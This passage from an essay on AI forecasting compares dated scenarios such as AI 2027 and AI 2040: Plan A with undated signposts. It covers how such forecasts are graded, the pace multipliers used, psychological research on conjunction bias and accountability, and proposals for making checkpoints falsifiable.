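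The chance falls to 27% with only three forecasters, so the size of the group matters. Very few people wrote year-by-year AI scenarios in 2021, which makes luck a weaker explanation for Kokotajlo's success. But the group is much larger if it includes everyone who made bold public claims about AI. Kokotajlo mentioned some who were too optimistic, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic who thought AGI would have arrived by now. He thinks they are far outnumbered by the people who dismissed AGI as science fiction for years. He also told Collier that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked," and Collier agreed.

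He may be right, but neither of them counted. Kokotajlo's example of somebody who was right early was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who predicted in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. People remember Legg's prediction partly because it now looks plausible, and AGI hasn't arrived yet.

Selection is a much smaller problem for the grades of *AI 2027*. The scenario attracted wide attention in 2025, before most of its checkpoints came due, so people chose to grade it for reasons other than its success. Its results for 2025 and 2026 are therefore less biased evidence of the authors' skill than the 2021 essay's results, though they are less striking.

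In response to the first year of those results, FutureSearch moved its date for the superhuman coder by a year and revised some other expectations. Its reviewer now thought it more likely that AI would become too good at hacking for defenders to handle, that the American government would get more involved, that companies would keep their best models to themselves, and that the public would learn of the most dangerous capabilities through leaks. The first three continue developments that had already begun.

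## Are dated scenarios more accountable than undated signposts?

Readers can hold an author to a dated prediction more easily than to an undated signpost, because the prediction fails if the event hasn't happened by its date. But the author usually still decides which predictions to grade, how much each one counts and whether a miss matters. An undated signpost with a precise threshold and an outside judge can be more useful than a vague dated prediction.

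To compare dated scenarios with undated signposts, it helps to ask whether a claim can fail, when readers would know, who decides whether it has failed, and what the author does afterwards.

### A checkpoint and a signpost compared

*AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is an undated signpost that requires AI progress at twice its previous fastest pace.

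The SWE-bench prediction failed. Anthropic's threshold can't fail in this way, because the company never predicted when it would cross it. If AI research has not sped up by 2040, Anthropic will not have missed a prediction. A signpost can still be misleading. If Anthropic crossed the threshold and progress fell back to its old rate a year later, the threshold would have been a poor sign of where AI was heading, but readers would learn this only after that year.

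Readers knew roughly when to check the SWE-bench score, although "mid-2025" was ambiguous until Lifland explained that he meant the end of August. Anthropic's threshold has no date, so readers have to keep watching for it, and Cotra and the company already disagree about whether it has been reached.

Anyone could look up SWE-bench scores, and several people did. But *AI 2027* had not specified which kind of score counted, so the measured rise was anywhere from 19% to 67% of the predicted one, depending on the score used. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold and has most of the evidence. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either, because of the redactions.

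After the SWE-bench miss, the AI Futures Project published the result, included it in the February average and left it out in August because it was old. The miss didn't require anyone to do anything else. An undated signpost can be better in this respect. When a company writes a threshold into its safety policy so that it will take more precautions after crossing it, readers can check whether it took them.

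Signposts can also help people rehearse a response to a crisis without knowing when it might come. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND in which each scenario is both an acute crisis for the United States and "a signpost on a path to a transformative AI future". Somebody playing the National Security Advisor leads the participants in discussing what the crisis means.

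A date doesn't guarantee that a claim can fail. Two of the five futures in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* include a market correction in 2028. But the government gives no likelihoods and expects the real future to combine elements of all five, so neither a crash nor a boom in 2028 would prove the report wrong. In one of the futures, growth picks up after 2030 if the obstacles to wider AI use disappear. If growth stays low, a defender can say that the obstacles remained. Such claims are acceptable in a document for testing policies, but a grader can't score them.

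### The case for dates

Dates let outsiders find errors early. In July 2025, less than four months after *AI 2027* came out, the LessWrong user wingspan compared its benchmark predictions with real scores. Nobody can check an undated signpost this way, because a lack of progress, even after four years, wouldn't contradict it.

Dates also push authors to publish their mistakes. The AI Futures Project put its numerical predictions and their outcomes in a public spreadsheet, so critics who disagree with the 65% average can calculate their own. The team has also admitted that it drew a graph incorrectly, overestimated the leading company's advantage and wrongly predicted a rise in public concern about AI. If it had predicted that public concern would grow as AI became more powerful, without giving a date, it would have had no mistake to report there.

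Dates also make it easier to ask critics for an alternative. Few people could meet Kokotajlo's 2021 challenge to produce an equally detailed story, but a critic can answer one dated claim without writing a scenario. Someone who doubts that a superhuman coder will exist in March 2027 can predict 2035 instead, and readers can compare the two forecasts. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to forecast that year's benchmark scores, revenues, AI uplift and public opinion, which doesn't require a story.

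Undated signposts can hide disagreement. Suppose two researchers agree that an AI running a large company alone would be a turning point. One expects this next year and the other in 2060. They would give a government very different advice, but both could sign the same list of signposts.

### The case against

Forecasters who grade their own scenario have a lot of freedom, because they choose which claims to extract, how to weigh them and which to drop later. For *AI 2027*'s 2025 predictions, estimates of actual progress ranged from 58% to 84% of the predicted pace depending only on which average was used.

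The AI Futures Project had sensible reasons for its choices, but it made those choices after seeing results. An author who wanted a flattering grade could do the same, and readers would find it hard to tell the difference.

Checkpoints also become less useful as the tests they rely on go out of date. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project listed the benchmarks it considered most important, and *AI 2027* had predictions for only one of them, the time horizon, because the others didn't exist when the team wrote it. A signpost such as "AI can do a month of a programmer's work without help" doesn't depend on a particular test, although somebody still has to decide when it has happened.

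Another drawback is that readers may think an author is more confident in a date than he is, as many did with the year in the title of *AI 2027*. Far fewer people read a footnote about uncertainty than see a title.

A forecaster may know the order of some events much better than their timing. She may be nearly certain that AI will be good at routine programming before it is good at choosing research projects, but have no idea whether the gap will be five months or fifteen years. She would have to invent a gap to write a dated scenario, but she can list signposts in order without claiming more than she believes.

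An ordered list of signposts can be proved wrong even if it has no dates. If the list puts automated coding before skill at choosing research projects, it would be wrong if AI became excellent at choosing projects while it still needed humans to write the code, whatever the year. This makes a sequence of signposts more accountable than a single one, though readers still don't know how long to wait.

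### Could a slower pace excuse every miss?

With a pace multiplier, a grader can describe nearly any late event as "on track but slower". *AI 2027* places a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If one appears in April 2029, 48 months after publication, the pace is 23 ÷ 48, or 0.48. If none exists by April 2035, a defender could say the pace is at most 0.19 and the coder is still coming.

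Lifland and Kokotajlo guard against this by first checking whether events are roughly on track. But they give no rule for deciding this and name no pace that would count as failure. They also expected that it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 whether AI takeoff would begin in 2027, so 21 months of checkpoints would probably not settle the scenario's most important claim.

If reality is following the same story more slowly, as the "slower" interpretation holds, every part should slow down by about the same factor. In February the multipliers ranged from 0.17 for AI R&D uplift to about 1.16 for revenue, a nearly sevenfold difference. Poor measurements and the team's lower estimate of uplift at the start explain some of the gap. Even so, no month in *AI 2027* combines the revenue and the uplift that the team found at the end of 2025, a mismatch that an average of 65% does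 not show.

Another test is to count from an event instead of the publication date. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. The authors thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower than in the story, which would stretch nine months to 45. If 45 months pass after a company develops a superhuman coder, with no deliberate slowdown and still no superintelligence, the scenario's account of the takeoff has failed, whether the coder arrived in 2027 or 2037.

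We could get an earlier answer from uplift. In the story, it rises from 4 to 10 in the three months after the superhuman coder appears, so at a fifth of that speed it should reach 10 within 15 months. If it were still at 4 by then, the idea that automated coding quickly leads to automated research would look wrong.

This fivefold range comes close to specifying in advance what would count as a failure, but the authors gave it to express their uncertainty. They didn't promise to give up the scenario if events fell outside the range, which applies only to 2027.

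For the years before the superhuman coder, a reasonable minimum would be one third of the scenario's pace. That would put the coder in January 2031, later than Lifland's April 2025 median of 2030. The scenario was therefore not close to failing in August 2026, when the team estimated a pace of 70–90%. The chapter about China had still failed, because a government that hasn't decided to merge its AI companies isn't necessarily moving slowly toward a merger.

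### Detail and confidence

Experiments support the worry that a detailed story seems more likely than it is. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations.

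The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it requires both events. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among 245 students, with a smaller difference. The students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood drowning over 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but 3.1% to a California earthquake causing such a flood.

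A plausible cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. After reading about the stolen model and the leaked memo in *AI 2027*, a reader may similarly think a government committee is more likely to take control of an AI company. The experiments used scenarios of a sentence or less, so they don't show how strong the effect is in a long story. The effect changes how readers judge a scenario beforehand, but it doesn't raise the later grades.

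In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In one group, 65% made the same error, giving a higher number for the second question. That share fell to 31% in a group first asked what percentage of the men were over 55, and to 25% in a group asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. Authors who estimate each part of a story separately may therefore be less likely to overrate the whole.

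The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem with considering many scenarios. In experiments described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts on Canada and Japan to imagine how various futures could come about. Afterwards, they judged so many of these futures likely that the probabilities they gave added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among those he called foxes, who combine ideas from many sources and were generally better forecasters.

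A team that writes five convincing scenarios could make the same mistake by giving each a 30% chance, for a total of 150%. That total is impossible if no two of the scenarios can both happen, but the team would notice only if it wrote the numbers down and added them up.

### When accountability helps

Accountability doesn't always make people more accurate. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of a large body of research, found that expecting to have to justify a judgment can reduce a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse, depending on the circumstances.

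Tetlock described when accountability helps in an interview with Government Executive (2017). People need to expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, because if they know what the audience wants to hear, they can simply say it. They also need to feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done, since people who have committed themselves may put their effort into defending the commitment.

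Scenario writers may be in a good position while writing, since they expect readers with many different views to check their work. They are in a worse position when grading it, because they are judging their own earlier statements in public. Lifland and Kokotajlo have been fairly hard on themselves, but independent graders would not face that pressure.

The best evidence for grading people on results comes from a much larger experiment, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). It studied over a thousand people in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. The tournament ran from August 2014 to June 2015 and included 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. Participants gave probabilities and could update them until each question was settled.

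The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups: one accountable for its accuracy, one for following good forecasting methods, one for both, and a control group. People in the accountable groups made better forecasts than the control group, and people accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their methods. The gap grew over time. But people accountable for their methods were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

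Earlier researchers had mostly warned against judging people by their results. Chang and colleagues point out that nearly all the earlier experiments took place in a single session, so people had little chance to learn from mistakes. They also caution that different methods, or quicker feedback on using them, might have changed the comparison.

The tournament supports the use of dates, because a forecaster can't learn from results that never come in. Until an undated signpost occurs, critics can examine only the forecaster's reasoning. But unlike *AI 2027*, the tournament set precise deadlines for its questions, collected probabilities from its participants, and gave them many results within a year.

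### Dates in a recommended plan

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, is also a year-by-year story, but the team recommends its events instead of predicting them. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. In the story, America makes only good choices, while other countries pursue their own interests. The United States and China track AI chips together and let AI advance at the same pace in both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best humans, use that AI to work out how to make more powerful AI safe, and allow superintelligence in 2040.

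In such a plan, a late event can be a success. If governments follow the plan but the safety problem takes longer than expected, superintelligence might arrive in 2060. Counting from 2026, that is a pace of 14 ÷ 34, or about 0.4. A grader of forecasts would call this slow, but the plan would have worked, because it allows the pause to last until the problem is solved. If superintelligence arrived in 2032, it would be ahead of schedule, but the plan would have failed. Alexander also writes that the final acceleration comes soon after AI takes over some government functions in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and could wait until 2100.

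If the two countries never make a deal, that would be weak evidence about the team's skill at forecasting. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the team gives "Plan A (or something like it)" a 5–20% chance of happening. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. A grader could score such a probability, but would first have to decide what counts as "something like it". For example, it is unclear whether a treaty that limited the size of AI models but didn't include inspections would qualify.

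Some of the plan's other numbers are forecasts, though most depend on somebody acting first:

| Claim | When a grader could check it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives in 2030 without decisive action by governments | At the end of 2030, if governments have not acted | AI Futures Project |
| Technology for monitoring datacentres takes one to two years to get ready | After somebody pays for a serious effort | Astral Codex Ten |
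| The two countries can find about 98.5% of existing AI chips | Only after they try, and hidden chips would still be hard to count | Astral Codex Ten |
| Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 | Only if governments follow the plan | Rodriguez and Cox |

The 2030 date is the easiest to test, but it comes from one story and may not be any author's median estimate. The dates for government action are better treated as deadlines. If governments want a deal in 2029 and the monitoring technology isn't ready, whether the plan can still work matters more than how far behind schedule it is.

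### How to make dated scenarios more accountable

Authors can fix most of these problems when they publish a scenario. They could put an entry for each important checkpoint in an appendix, where it wouldn't interrupt the story. An entry for the SWE-bench prediction might have looked like this, with an invented probability:

> There is a 35% probability that, by 31 August 2025, a company will have published a score of at least 85% on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt at each problem. The best such score today is 62.3%.

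Stating the deadline, the starting score and the number of attempts would have prevented most of the later arguments about this prediction. Stating a probability would have shown whether the authors expected the event. If they gave each of 20 such checkpoints a 35% chance, they would expect about seven hits, so a critic couldn't reasonably fault them for 13 misses.

Later events in a scenario need both a conditional probability and an overall one, because authors write each year assuming that their predictions for earlier years came true. An author might give a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by August 2027 if a superhuman coder exists by March, but only a 10% chance overall. If no such coder exists by March, a grader can't test the 60% but can still score the 10%.

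Authors should also say at publication which checkpoints will count, how they will average the results and what they will do if somebody changes a test. They can drop old predictions later to measure the current pace, as the AI Futures Project did in August, but they should publish the average for the full list alongside the newer one.

At least two people who did not work on the scenario should then grade it separately before comparing results. Outside grades can differ greatly from an author's own. Armstrong's nine volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 only about half the success rate that he had given them. Letting a critic choose half the checkpoints would also prevent an author from listing only easy ones. The authors could reply to the grades but not change them.

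Authors should also state what would make them abandon the scenario. For *AI 2027*, that could be a pace below one third in two consecutive yearly gradings, or a superhuman coder that fails to raise uplift to 10 within 15 months. The authors could still think AI was dangerous, but they would stop using the scenario to estimate what happens next.

Signposts need fewer changes. An author can set regular dates for checking whether an event has happened without predicting when it will. Anthropic could ask METR to decide every six months whether the company had crossed its threshold, and Anthropic could say in advance which precautions it would take within 30 days if so. A forecaster who can't give a likely year for an event can often still name a year and say she would be very surprised if the event hadn't happened by then.
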